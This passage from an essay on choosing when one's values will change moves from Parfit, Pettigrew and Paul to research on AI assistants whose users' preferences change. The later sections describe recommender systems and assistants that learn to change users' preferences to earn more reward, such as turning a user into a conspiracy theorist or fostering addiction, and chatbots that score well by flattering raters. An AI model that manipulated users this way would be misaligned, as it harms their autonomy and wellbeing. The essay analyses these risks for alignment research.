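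Suppose that at twenty-five the nobleman is 90 per cent confident that he ought to give the land away, but expects his confidence to have dropped to 50 per cent on average by the time he is fifty. If he trusted everything that was going to change his mind, the rule would require him to be 50 per cent confident today. He can stay at 90 only if he thinks that much of the change will be corruption. He may be right, but he should at least ask what he expects to persuade him, because he can already weigh any arguments he can name.

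He could also ask for a different promise. Suppose, by his present values, giving the land away is worth 10 if it helps the peasants and −10 if it harms them, perhaps because moneylenders would soon own the land. Keeping the land is worth 0. He thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he will keep his ideals, a 45 per cent chance that comfort will weaken them, and a 15 per cent chance that he will discover the gift would do harm. The gift would help in the first two cases.

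| What his wife does if he asks for the land back | Expected value at twenty-five |
|---|---|
| Always consents | 4 |
| Always refuses | 7 |
| Consents only if he has discovered the harm | 8.5 |

In Parfit's story, the wife promises a flat refusal, which is the middle row. Letting her use her judgment, the bottom row, is better as long as she can tell a discovery from an excuse. If she misjudges a fraction e of his requests, using her judgment has a value of 8.5 − 6e, so it is the better choice if she is wrong less than a quarter of the time, and a flat refusal is better if she is wrong more often. A flat refusal would itself be a mistake if the young man expected more than half of his possible changes of mind to come from discovering the harm.

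Some changes are neither learning nor corruption. Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed. He will soon stop caring, without deciding that her success matters less. The Russian might likewise lose interest in land reform because he has become absorbed in music. His younger self would then have no new view about the land to trust or distrust. The rule gives the young man no reason to defer to such a change, but he can't call it corruption either, unless he thinks people must keep caring about everything that once moved them.

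The main difficulty with the rule is that a person's present values also determine which processes he trusts. Suppose that after years of running the estates, the older man thinks families have a claim to land they have looked after for generations. He has discovered no new fact that his younger self would accept as decisive. The young man says owning land has biased his older self, who replies that nobody can understand an estate without running one. Each has a standard of good judgment that supports his own conclusion.

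Parfit raises a related problem for the deliberative version of the present-aim theory. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A defender of the deliberative version might reply that nobody thinking clearly would have that preference. But if "thinking clearly" excludes the preference by definition, the defender has already judged the desire irrational. The young man does the same if he trusts only the kinds of experience that leave people socialists.

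One reply is that he can judge a process without considering which beliefs it produces. If a year in a village turned his conservative cousin into a socialist, he would probably call it an education. He should then say the same if a year in a village turned a socialist into a conservative. This test catches the crudest bias, but a careful partisan could pass it by choosing a process that nearly always leads to the same conclusion. If he knows that his comrades will tell him to give the land away and his neighbors will tell him to keep it, he can determine the answer by choosing which group to ask, just as the child determined its career by choosing which parent to ask. So he also needs a process whose outcome he can't control.

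Another reply is that nobody can avoid the circle. If the young man leaves the decision to his older self, he does so because he now thinks that older people judge better. People also use their present beliefs to decide what counts as evidence, and they don't give up learning for that reason. This is correct, but mistaken beliefs about the world often lead to failures that their holders can't explain away. A woman who wrongly thinks she can fly will discover her mistake if she tries, whereas a man who has wrongly stopped caring about the peasants may live comfortably for decades without noticing anything wrong.

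The critical version of the present-aim theory offers a standard that doesn't depend on either man's opinion. Parfit thinks a concern is irrational if it draws an arbitrary line, as when somebody cares greatly about people who live within a mile of his home and very little about anyone further away. If the older man gave land only to peasants within a mile of his house, and had no reason for the limit except distance, even he should see that something was wrong. But neither a belief in inherited property nor a belief in giving estates to the people who farm them is arbitrary in this way.

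That leaves much to the wife's judgment, which is a partly independent check because her idea of a good reason may differ from her husband's at either age. But he chose her when he was a socialist, perhaps because she agreed with him, and by the time he asks, a comfortable life may have changed her views as much as his.

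## Whether to become a parent when parenthood will change one's values

The young nobleman could dismiss his older self's values as corrupt, but that is harder to do with the values of a parent who has come to care about a child more than almost anything else. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018 draft, published 2019) begins with his own long struggle over whether to adopt. He disliked the prospect that adopting would leave him less time for his friends. But he had watched some of his friends become parents and start to value time with their child above time with their friends, though they liked those friends as much as before. His present values might therefore favor staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favor adopting.

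Suppose his present self scores adopting at 4 and not adopting at 6. If he adopts, his later self will score that life at 9. If he doesn't, his later self will have settled into a childless life and will score it at 7. A current-reward optimiser uses his present scores, 4 and 6, and stays childless. An agent that scores each life by the values it would have while living it uses 9 and 7, and adopts. Both agents forecast the future correctly and differ only in which scores they use.

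### Experiences that are hard to value beforehand

Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) suggests that decision theory works only for middle-sized decisions, much as Newtonian physics works only for middle-sized objects. An article on her work (Oxford University Press, 2021) illustrates the small end with somebody who faces a shelf of identical corn flakes boxes and, having no reason to deliberate, just picks one. The big decisions she has in mind, such as having a child or emigrating, are choices that people make knowingly and can't reverse, that change who they are, and that leave them thinking about the life they didn't choose. Decision theory needs a fixed set of values, and these choices replace those values.

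The philosopher L. A. Paul adds a second difficulty. She calls an experience *transformative* if it changes what a person cares about and also teaches them what it is like, which they can learn only by having it. She compares becoming a parent to becoming a vampire. Friends who have become vampires may all recommend it, but they are vampires now, and no human can know what being a vampire is like. If the same is true of parenthood, Pettigrew can't put the 9 into his calculation, because he can't know how it would feel to live that life.

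Someone deciding whether to become a parent could still find out how other people have responded to parenthood. In *Becoming a Vampire*, a chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul accepts that a person could decide from impersonal facts of this kind, but finds it an unsatisfying way to make such a personal choice.

Pettigrew replies that we can treat the unknown score as one more uncertain fact. Suppose that, after talking to parents, someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they would score parenthood at 9 and a 20 per cent chance that they would score it at 1. The average is 7.4, slightly above the 7 for a childless life. This answers the claim that no calculation is possible, but it doesn't make the calculation reliable, since parents who regret having children may not admit it. It also doesn't answer Paul's complaint that a person who decides from statistics has left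 their own point of view out of a decision about their own life.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to treating a change in values as the result of a single decision. People often work towards a new value over years. A student may take a music class because she senses there is something in classical music she can't yet hear. She knows she can't fully justify the class by what she values now, but she expects to understand her reasons better as she learns. This account is convincing for somebody who already wants the new value, but less helpful for a man whose first choice is not to adopt and who feels no pull towards the values of a parent.

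### Three solutions that Pettigrew rejects

One solution is to deny that values change at all. Suppose that on Monday a friend offers to bring Pettigrew ice cream on Friday. He likes lemon sorbet early in the week and dark chocolate at the end, so he should ask for chocolate, even though he would rather eat lemon when he is asked. He values the pleasure of eating throughout, and only the source of the pleasure changes. His brother once joked that he didn't want to learn to like broccoli because he would end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because the brother is judging a future taste by his present one.

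Pettigrew accepts this solution for tastes. To extend it to parenthood, he would have to say that he has always valued getting whatever he prefers at the time. The value of each moment of his life would then depend only on how well it satisfied his preferences at that moment. But people also care about things outside the present moment. Pettigrew imagines a writer who, throughout the years she spends writing a novel, longs to have finished it, but who stops caring about it once it is done. She never has what she wants at the time, so under this rule she shouldn't write the novel, although writing it would be reasonable. Under the same rule, people should exchange their values for any others that would be slightly better satisfied, however much they care about the ones they have.

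Another solution is to follow the preferences people wish they had. Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness and dislikes jokes, but he would like to be a little more frivolous. On this view, he should spend time with his friend Gail, because he will pick up her attitudes. Similarly, somebody who prefers to stay childless but wishes he wanted children should adopt. Pettigrew finds something close to this view in Ullmann-Margalit. The solution doesn't help when the wish changes along with the preference. A man might now be glad that he prefers a childless life but, as a parent, be just as glad that he prefers parenthood. Asking which of those wishes he wishes he had only moves the conflict up a level. There is also no obvious reason to favor a wish over the preference it conflicts with. A man who enjoys reality television but wishes he enjoyed Handel could drop the wish instead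 of changing his taste.

The remaining solution treats values as opinions about what is objectively worthwhile. A change of values is then a change of belief, and the person can decide using his present beliefs, which already take account of any later beliefs he has reason to trust. Pettigrew adds a case between learning and distortion. Suppose the evidence justifies any confidence between 44 and 47 per cent that the stock market will crash. A man who is 45 per cent confident and knows he will drift to 46 without learning anything isn't irrational now and won't be later, so he has no duty to move to 46 today.

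Pettigrew thinks this solution could handle every case, but he rejects it because it requires too many objective facts about value. There would have to be an objective answer to whether a life among books is better than a life among nature, and how much better. This objection is strong for careers and hobbies. It is weaker for the nobleman, who thought the peasants had a right to his land whatever he came to feel. Somebody who believes in a few objective values could use this solution for those values and look for another solution for the rest.

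### An average over selves

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person as a group, whose members are the person's past, present and future selves. The present self makes the group's decisions for now and will later hand that power to its successor. It should score each possible future by a weighted average of the scores that the selves in that future give it. Leaving past selves aside, let *w* be the weight on the present self:

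- Adopting is worth 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*.
- Not adopting is worth 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − *w*.

The two are equal when *w* is 0.5.

| Weight on the present self | Adopting | Not adopting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | Stays childless |
| 0.7 | 5.5 | 6.3 | Stays childless |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 | Adopts |
| 0 | 9 | 7 | Adopts |

The top row is current-reward optimisation, which Pettigrew calls a tyranny of the current self because it lets people escape their present values only when doing so serves those values. The bottom row gives the present self no weight. Uncertainty about parenthood shifts the turning point. If the parent's score averages 7.4 instead of 9, he should adopt only if the weight on his present self is below one sixth.

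Pettigrew averages only values. For factual questions, such as how likely an adoption is to go well, he uses present beliefs alone. All of a person's selves want their beliefs to be true, so a later self has no complaint if the present one makes its best estimate from everything it knows, including what it expects to believe later. He thinks values do not aim at truth, so a decision that ignores a self's values treats that self unfairly.

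Pettigrew argues for a weighted average, rather than some other formula, on the grounds that a group's scores should be no further from its members' scores than they have to be. Suppose three friends score going to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and playing darts at 6, 9 and 3. Group scores of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be wrong, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three friends' scores. Pettigrew shows that if one measures straight-line distance, as between points on a map, every set of group scores that isn't a weighted average has this fault. The argument supports averaging but doesn't restrict the weights, so it favors neither adopting nor staying childless.

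### Whether the scores share a scale

The example makes the large assumption that all the scores are on one scale. A person's utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, can be written on different scales. Adding the same number to all of a self's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, so we could subtract 3 from all the parent's scores and write his 9 as a 6. Adopting would then be worth 6 − 2*w*, which is less than 7 − *w* at any weight, so the man would never adopt.

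In an ordinary group, subtracting 3 from one member's scores would lower every option's total equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Here it lowers only the total for adopting, because the man's parent self exists only if he adopts. Pettigrew concludes that the selves' scores need a common zero as well as a common unit.

He considers several ways to find them. One is to give every self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. But then someone could raise his score for lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse form of torture, because the ice cream would then rank further above his worst outcome. Another is to look for an outcome that both selves value equally. This fails because a complete description of an outcome includes whether the man is a parent, which the two selves value differently.

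Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences in value. The man might judge that the value he places on a certain life as a parent would rise by as much as the gap he now sees between two other lives. Two such comparisons are enough to fix the scale. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask people for them, and it probably is for someone who is already a parent and can remember what mattered to him before. But the man who has to decide can't yet make these comparisons from experience, so Paul's difficulty returns when the scale has to be fixed. He can ask parents for their own comparisons, but then he has to guess how closely he resembles them.

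The scores also depend on how much detail the descriptions contain. Suppose that, some years after adopting, the man will love his child's actual temperament but won't yet be sure what it is. He will score a child with that temperament at 9 and a child with the opposite one at 3. His later self will then give the outcome the average, 6, if it is described only as "adopting", but 9 if the description includes the child's temperament, and this difference may change the decision. Pettigrew accepts that his rule has this weakness. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about, which is clear in principle but hard for someone who doesn't yet know what he will care about.

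### Becoming easy to please

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, defends the view in the bottom row of the table. He argues that we should compare two lives by how much the person would favor each while leading it, ignoring how they would feel about a life they never led. Suppose a woman would detest both lives if she led the first, scoring each at −20, and would love both if she led the second, scoring each at 20. She would be indifferent between them in either case, so a rule based only on her preferences between them would rank the lives equally. Bykvist finds that absurd, since she would hate the first life if she led it and love the second if she led that instead.

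He draws the same lesson in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the article whose title Pettigrew's book echoes, from the case of someone who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. This person will wish for the other life either way, so no choice will avoid regret. But they can still ask which life they would like more while living it.

Bykvist's rule is persuasive as an account of which life would be better for somebody, but as a rule for choosing it has the same flaw as the chess program that replaced its goal with one that anything would satisfy. Suppose a treatment would make the man content with whatever happened to him. After the treatment he would score his life at 10, though he now scores that life at 0. The rule favors the treatment over adopting, which scores 9, and over staying childless, which scores 7.

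Bykvist has a partial defense, because he counts only attitudes that are rational and autonomous, which may exclude contentment from a drug. He also admits that some ideals don't depend on whether a person goes on holding them. For example, he wants to be honest in the future even if he becomes dishonest and stops minding. He assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, so his rule doesn't cover conflicts between earlier and later attitudes.

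A weighted average does better here. The treatment is worth 10(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight on the present self, so it is the best option only if *w* is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.5 the man adopts, and above 0.5 he stays childless. A moderate weight therefore lets him grow into a parent's values without letting him pursue contentment regardless of what he values now. But this depends on a limit to how content a self can be. If the treated self scored its life at 50, *w* would have to be about 0.88 for him to refuse the treatment.

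Later gladness favors an option only when the person would be more glad of it than of the alternative. Giving weight to later selves therefore doesn't excuse a bad choice just because the person will come to be glad of it, as some people worry it would. Pettigrew's character Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love that child and won't wish she had waited, but she would also love a child conceived later. Suppose that as a mother she would score life with either child at 9, and that she now scores conceiving at once at 2 and waiting at 8. Her later scores are equal, so waiting is better as long as her present scores have any weight.

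### Who sets the weights

In a review, Strohmaier (2021) calls Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* "a general and ambitious recipe" for agents with changing values. Burri (2022), also reviewing the book, objects that the recipe doesn't specify how much weight to give each self. On Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. In the adoption example, a man who wants to adopt can choose a weight of 0.4 for his present self, a man who doesn't can choose 0.6, and both choices count as rational.

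Pettigrew offers advice about how much weight it is reasonable to give past and future selves. In a post for Open for Debate, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he argues that people owe something to their other selves, much as they do to other people. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves deserve some if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. He admits that this advice still allows many different weightings.

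His book adds that people may give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to them, for instance through shared memories and values. This counts against the treatment that makes the man content with anything, since the treated self would have little in common with him. At a weight of 0.05, that self's score of 50 would add only 2.5. But closeness also counts against becoming a parent. Suppose the man gives his present self a weight of 0.6 if he adopts, because parenthood would change him a lot, and 0.4 if he doesn't. Adopting is then worth 6 and not adopting 6.6, so he stays childless. If the weight were 0.4 in both cases, he would adopt.

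Burri tests closeness on two savers. Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness favors his present self, so he should make the promise, which seems right. Fernanda wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, which seems wrong. Burri suggests that Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. The theory allows this but doesn't determine which values are better, so Fernanda would have to judge that by what she believes now. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

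Giving more weight to the values one holds when choosing also brings back time inconsistency. Suppose Fernando's younger self scores giving the money to charity at 10 and spending it on portraits at 0, and his older self does the reverse. If each gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, the younger Fernando values charity at 6 and portraits at 4, and the older one the reverse. Without a binding contract, he will plan to give the money to charity and later spend it on portraits. A pension company could charge him a fee to sign up and another to cancel, leaving him with the portraits he would have had anyway and less money to pay for them.

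Fixed weights would prevent this. If both selves gave the younger self a weight of 0.6, the older Fernando would carry out the plan, but he would give up what he now wants for the sake of someone who no longer exists. Equal weights would also stop the reversal, but in this example they leave charity and portraits tied at 5. Pettigrew prefers to deny that being exploitable makes a person irrational. His comparison of a person to a group gives this some support. A country may pay to join a treaty under one government and pay again to leave it under the next, without either government making a mistake by its own standards. But the country has still paid twice, so even if Fernando is rational, he has a reason to ask for a contract he can't cancel.

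## An AI assistant whose user's preferences change

Fernando needed somebody who would refuse him later, and an AI assistant could do the same for many smaller decisions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what she wants now or obey her and make her earlier instruction worthless.

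In another version of the story, the assistant helps cause the change. Its designers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly content.

The chess program and the gridworld agent had goals of their own that might change. Here the assistant's objective stays fixed while Alice's preferences change, so the assistant has no conflict with its later self. But its designers still have to decide whether to score its plans by Alice's present preferences or her later ones, and that decision determines whether the assistant gains by changing her preferences.

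### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues add one thing to the usual description of a reinforcement learning task, the user's *cognitive state*, θ. It covers whatever affects how the user judges events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the user
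- A, the assistant's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a user in cognitive state θ gives to that step, with one such function for every θ

A user in one cognitive state can score steps that happen when she is in another. For example, Alice can say in January what she thinks of eating a burger in June, even if her preferences will have changed by then. A policy is optimal for a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total reward under R_θ, the reward function the user has in that state. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every θ that the user could reach.

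In the simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores each step as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he were to become a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing. It is therefore unclear whose preferences the assistant should follow.

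One way to choose a policy is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. Natural Bob scores the first batch of conspiracy theories at −100, and influenced Bob scores every later batch at 100. Over H steps, influencing Bob totals 100H − 200 and doing nothing totals 10H, so doing nothing is better over two steps (20 to 0), but influencing him is better over three (100 to 30) or more. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, because the reward for each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

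A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This assumes that the two Bobs' scores share a scale. Maximizing real-time reward also has an odd consequence when both Bobs prefer inaction. Suppose that at every step natural Bob scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while influenced Bob scores them at 25 and 20. The system will still influence Bob at every step but the last, because 20 from an influenced Bob is more than 5 from a natural one. The child who asked its mother made the same kind of trade when it gave up a guaranteed point to get an easier goal.

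The system could instead score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start, an objective called *initial reward*. This is the nearest counterpart to current-reward optimisation, with the user's reward function in place of the agent's. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the best policy would be to draw him back in, whatever he now wanted. Relearning his preferences every month wouldn't necessarily change this, because each time he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

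### Derek, the reluctant poet

Even an assistant scored by its user's initial preferences can have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

The best policy by Derek's initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep pushing. This changes his preferences, and from then on he scores each step at −10. The assistant gains nothing from this change, which is a side effect of the poetry, just as the TI-ignoring agent crossed the user's square only because the square was on the way to the rocks. Since the −10 could be any number, there is no limit to how miserable such a policy could make someone.

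Derek said he wanted to write even if it made him less happy, so pushing him to write may be defensible in the first year. It is much harder to defend after ten years, when it serves only a preference he no longer has.

An assistant could avoid this by switching to Derek's latest preferences before each step, as a TI-ignoring agent switches to its latest reward function. It would then encourage Derek when he was ambitious and leave him alone when he was unhappy. But if his ambition came back whenever he stopped writing, the assistant would push him into poetry again and again.

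### How far ahead the assistant plans

Influencing Bob takes three steps to increase reward, so designers might try to prevent it by having the system plan only one or two steps ahead. Theorem 1 in the paper shows why a long horizon is risky. It covers users with two possible cognitive states, in a finite world where each action has only one possible result in a given situation and the change from the first cognitive state to the second is permanent. Let r₁ be the best average real-time reward per step that the system can get in the long run without changing the user, and r₂ an average it can get after changing the user. If r₂ is greater than r₁, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the user once the horizon is long enough.

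The proof depends on the change causing a limited loss, while the gain of r₂ − r₁ per step continues forever. If Bob's conversion were permanent, the system would lose 110 points on the first step, by getting −100 instead of 10, and gain 90 on each later step. A stronger objection from natural Bob would only increase the number of steps needed for a net gain. If he scored the conspiracy theories at −10,000, influencing him would still be worthwhile over a horizon of 113 steps or more. He could protect himself by exaggerating his objection in proportion to the horizon, but influenced Bob could exaggerate too.

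Short horizons also cause problems. In another of the paper's examples, a user enjoys clickbait when it appears but then becomes disillusioned and gives lower scores to whatever the system recommends. A system that plans one step ahead serves clickbait, because the disillusionment comes later. A system that plans further ahead serves proper news, though in a session of fixed length it still serves clickbait at the last step. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid annoying its users may also learn to addict them. No simple rule connects the horizon to the incentive to influence users, and Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps.

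It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site picks each video by predicting how long the user will then stay, and regularly retrains the predictor on what users did. The prediction covers the rest of the session, and each round of retraining improves the choices that later predictions are based on. If the predictions are accurate enough, the site ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session, even though each choice looks short-sighted.

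### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues describe a second user, Diana, whose scores are identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI trainer can either nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or leave her tired. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energized Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would side with natural Bob over the conspiracy theorist and with energized Diana over the tired one, but no formula that uses only these scores can do both.

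Treating the user's state of mind as part of the state of the world doesn't help. A single reward function could then depend on it, but designers would still have to decide what reward to assign when natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree. Scoring each step by the preferences Bob has at the time is the same as using real-time reward. This difficulty remains even though the analysis assumes that the assistant knows how the user would score every step in every cognitive state, which is more than the robots that learn their user's goal could ever observe.

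Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(t; θ) is the score that a user in cognitive state θ gives to step t. The user's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_end at the end.

| Objective | What the assistant maximizes | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θ_end) | People often judge best in hindsight | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
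| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | If later preferences don't count, there seems no reason to change them | Locks in an influenced Bob; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ without the assistant) × R(t; θ) | People also change without AI, and the assistant should respect that | Pushes Derek into poetry; serves clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only policies under which preferences develop as they would without the assistant | This rules out influence altogether | Rules out helpful influence too; often leaves only inaction |
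| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the present step only | An assistant that ignores the future can't scheme to change it | Serves clickbait; is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ*) for one chosen θ* | Some states of mind judge better than others | Somebody has to choose θ*; can still push Derek into poetry |
| ParetoUD | No sum: the policy must be Pareto-efficient among those that every θ scores at least as high as inaction | The assistant should leave no version of the user worse off | Often permits only inaction |

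Final reward resembles how companies have trained chatbots on people's ratings. The rater judges an answer after reading all of it, so an answer that flatters or misleads the rater can score well. Pettigrew's weighted average would be a compromise between these objectives, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

### Three compromises

*Natural-shifts reward* scores the assistant's behavior by the preferences the user would have had without it, much as the counterfactual child scored its career by what its mother would have said. This avoids the lock-in that initial reward causes. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, inaction would return him to his natural state after one step, so the assistant shows him one last batch of conspiracy theories and then stops. But without an assistant, Derek would go on dreaming of poetry, so the assistant still makes him a poet. And if a user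 would have drifted into worse opinions without the assistant, the assistant serves those opinions.

Designers also have to define "without the assistant". Researchers who study how social media amplify certain posts have compared the platforms' feeds with chronological feeds, other recommender systems, random recommendations and no platform at all. Each comparison could give a different answer about how much a feed has changed someone.

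Under *constrained real-time reward*, the assistant may maximize real-time reward, but only with policies that leave every possible course of the user's preferences exactly as likely as it would have been without the assistant. This protects Derek, who stays out of poetry. Bob stays as he is, and the reader of clickbait gets news. However, the rule also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana, and it would make a therapy chatbot or a tutor pointless. In most of the paper's examples, only inaction satisfies it. Almost anything an assistant does will change its user a little, so a usable version would have to allow a specified amount of change.

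*ParetoUD* allows influence if every version of the user approves of the result. UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means that the policy's expected total is at least as high as inaction's under every reachable θ. The rule then excludes any policy that could be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues see this as generalizing Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires that a person approve of the nudge both before and after it. An advantage is that the assistant never has to compare one self's points with another's.

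The rule works well for a user called Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is better, but all of them think staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore push Taylor towards either career, but it must not do nothing.

In Bob's case, by contrast, only inaction passes. Over ten steps, natural Bob scores inaction at 100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories just once, his total falls to 90 − 100, or −10, so even a policy with a 1 per cent chance of showing them once would lower his expected total. The same happens whenever one reachable version of the user strictly prefers inaction to everything else. The more ways a person could turn out, the more likely it is that one version will have this preference.

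Even versions of the user who will exist only if the assistant creates them have this veto. Suppose the assistant could also teach natural Bob to check his sources, and he wants it to. Influenced Bob would hate the lessons, so ParetoUD forbids them, even though nobody has influenced Bob yet. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if an assistant can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

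ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD allows this, since every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But the anxious Charlie scores his days at −5. No version of him can object to becoming anxious, because each reward function in this model scores the steps and can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

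### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They think that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and that such influence isn't bad in itself. They would let an assistant pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being within five limits:

- Inner coherence: it may not create too much conflict between the user's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
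- Reflective endorsement: the user may not regret the result too much at the end.
- Bounded influence: the user's preferences may not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape the user's preferences may not grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the assistant is of what the user wants, the more it must keep the user's options open.

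These limits do better than the eight objectives on some of the cases above. Reflective endorsement would protect Derek the poet, because he regrets the result. It would not protect Bob, who is delighted to be a conspiracy theorist, but epistemic integrity would if his theories are false. Neither limit stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Kanwal and Tran can distinguish her case from Bob's because they model a person's beliefs separately from their wants. That separation doesn't help when someone's values change without any factual error, since Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements from the rule.

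Bounded influence seems to be the adjustable version that constrained real-time reward needs. Let Δₜ be the distance at step t between the preferences the user is expected to have with the assistant and those expected under the baseline. Every Δₜ must stay below a limit, and so must their sum. But the sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If the limit on the sum is 10 and the assistant permanently shifts a user's preferences by 0.5, the sum reaches the limit after twenty steps, even if the user welcomes the change. Designers can avoid this by choosing another baseline. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a pupil with a human tutor as the baseline, because a human tutor would also change the pupil's preferences.

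Much then depends on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave it open, along with the limits and the way to measure distance, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone who is already addicted. Under their proposal, designers still have to make the value judgments that Carroll and colleagues found unavoidable, but they must write those judgments down.

Other researchers worry more about assistants that fail to keep up with their users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a 2026 paper, criticizes personalized assistants for aiming at the preferences they currently infer, as if neither the user nor society would change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant notices such changes. In one item, a user nervous about a debate liked comforting stories in September but has preferred step-by-step plans since November, so the assistant gets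 the mark only if it offers a plan.

This marking is sensible because events in the user's life caused the change. If the assistant had caused it, the same marking scheme would reward the assistant for following a preference it had created. The test's designers recorded the cause of each change, and a real assistant would need a similar record to separate legitimate changes from those it should ignore. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also draws this distinction.

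### Lock-in that nobody planned

The system that converted Bob had something to gain by it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how opinions could become entrenched even if no system gains anything. Language models learn opinions from people and repeat them back, which makes people more confident in those opinions. The next models then learn from these more confident people.

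In the mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number, and each gets a little new evidence at each step. The language model gives each user's reported opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the language model's opinion a weight of λ₂. The users treat the language model as an independent source, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice.

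Every two steps, this loop multiplies the weight of old opinions by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that product is below 1, old opinions fade and the group finds the right answer. If it is above 1, their weight grows exponentially while new evidence arrives only at a steady rate. Chance in the first few observations then decides the result, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both slightly above 0.1. But people may give less weight to a large crowd than to a few friends, as Qiu and colleagues point out, so having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

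They also simulated 100 people who discussed four topics from a Reddit forum and consulted an "authority" that actually summarized their own opinions. On every topic, opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, because the same small language model played all 100 people and the authority.

Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence in 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. In messages about morality, politics or religion, the variety of ideas fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. By the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, updates seemed to reduce variety by all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence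 preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. People may also write about fewer topics without becoming more fixed in their opinions.

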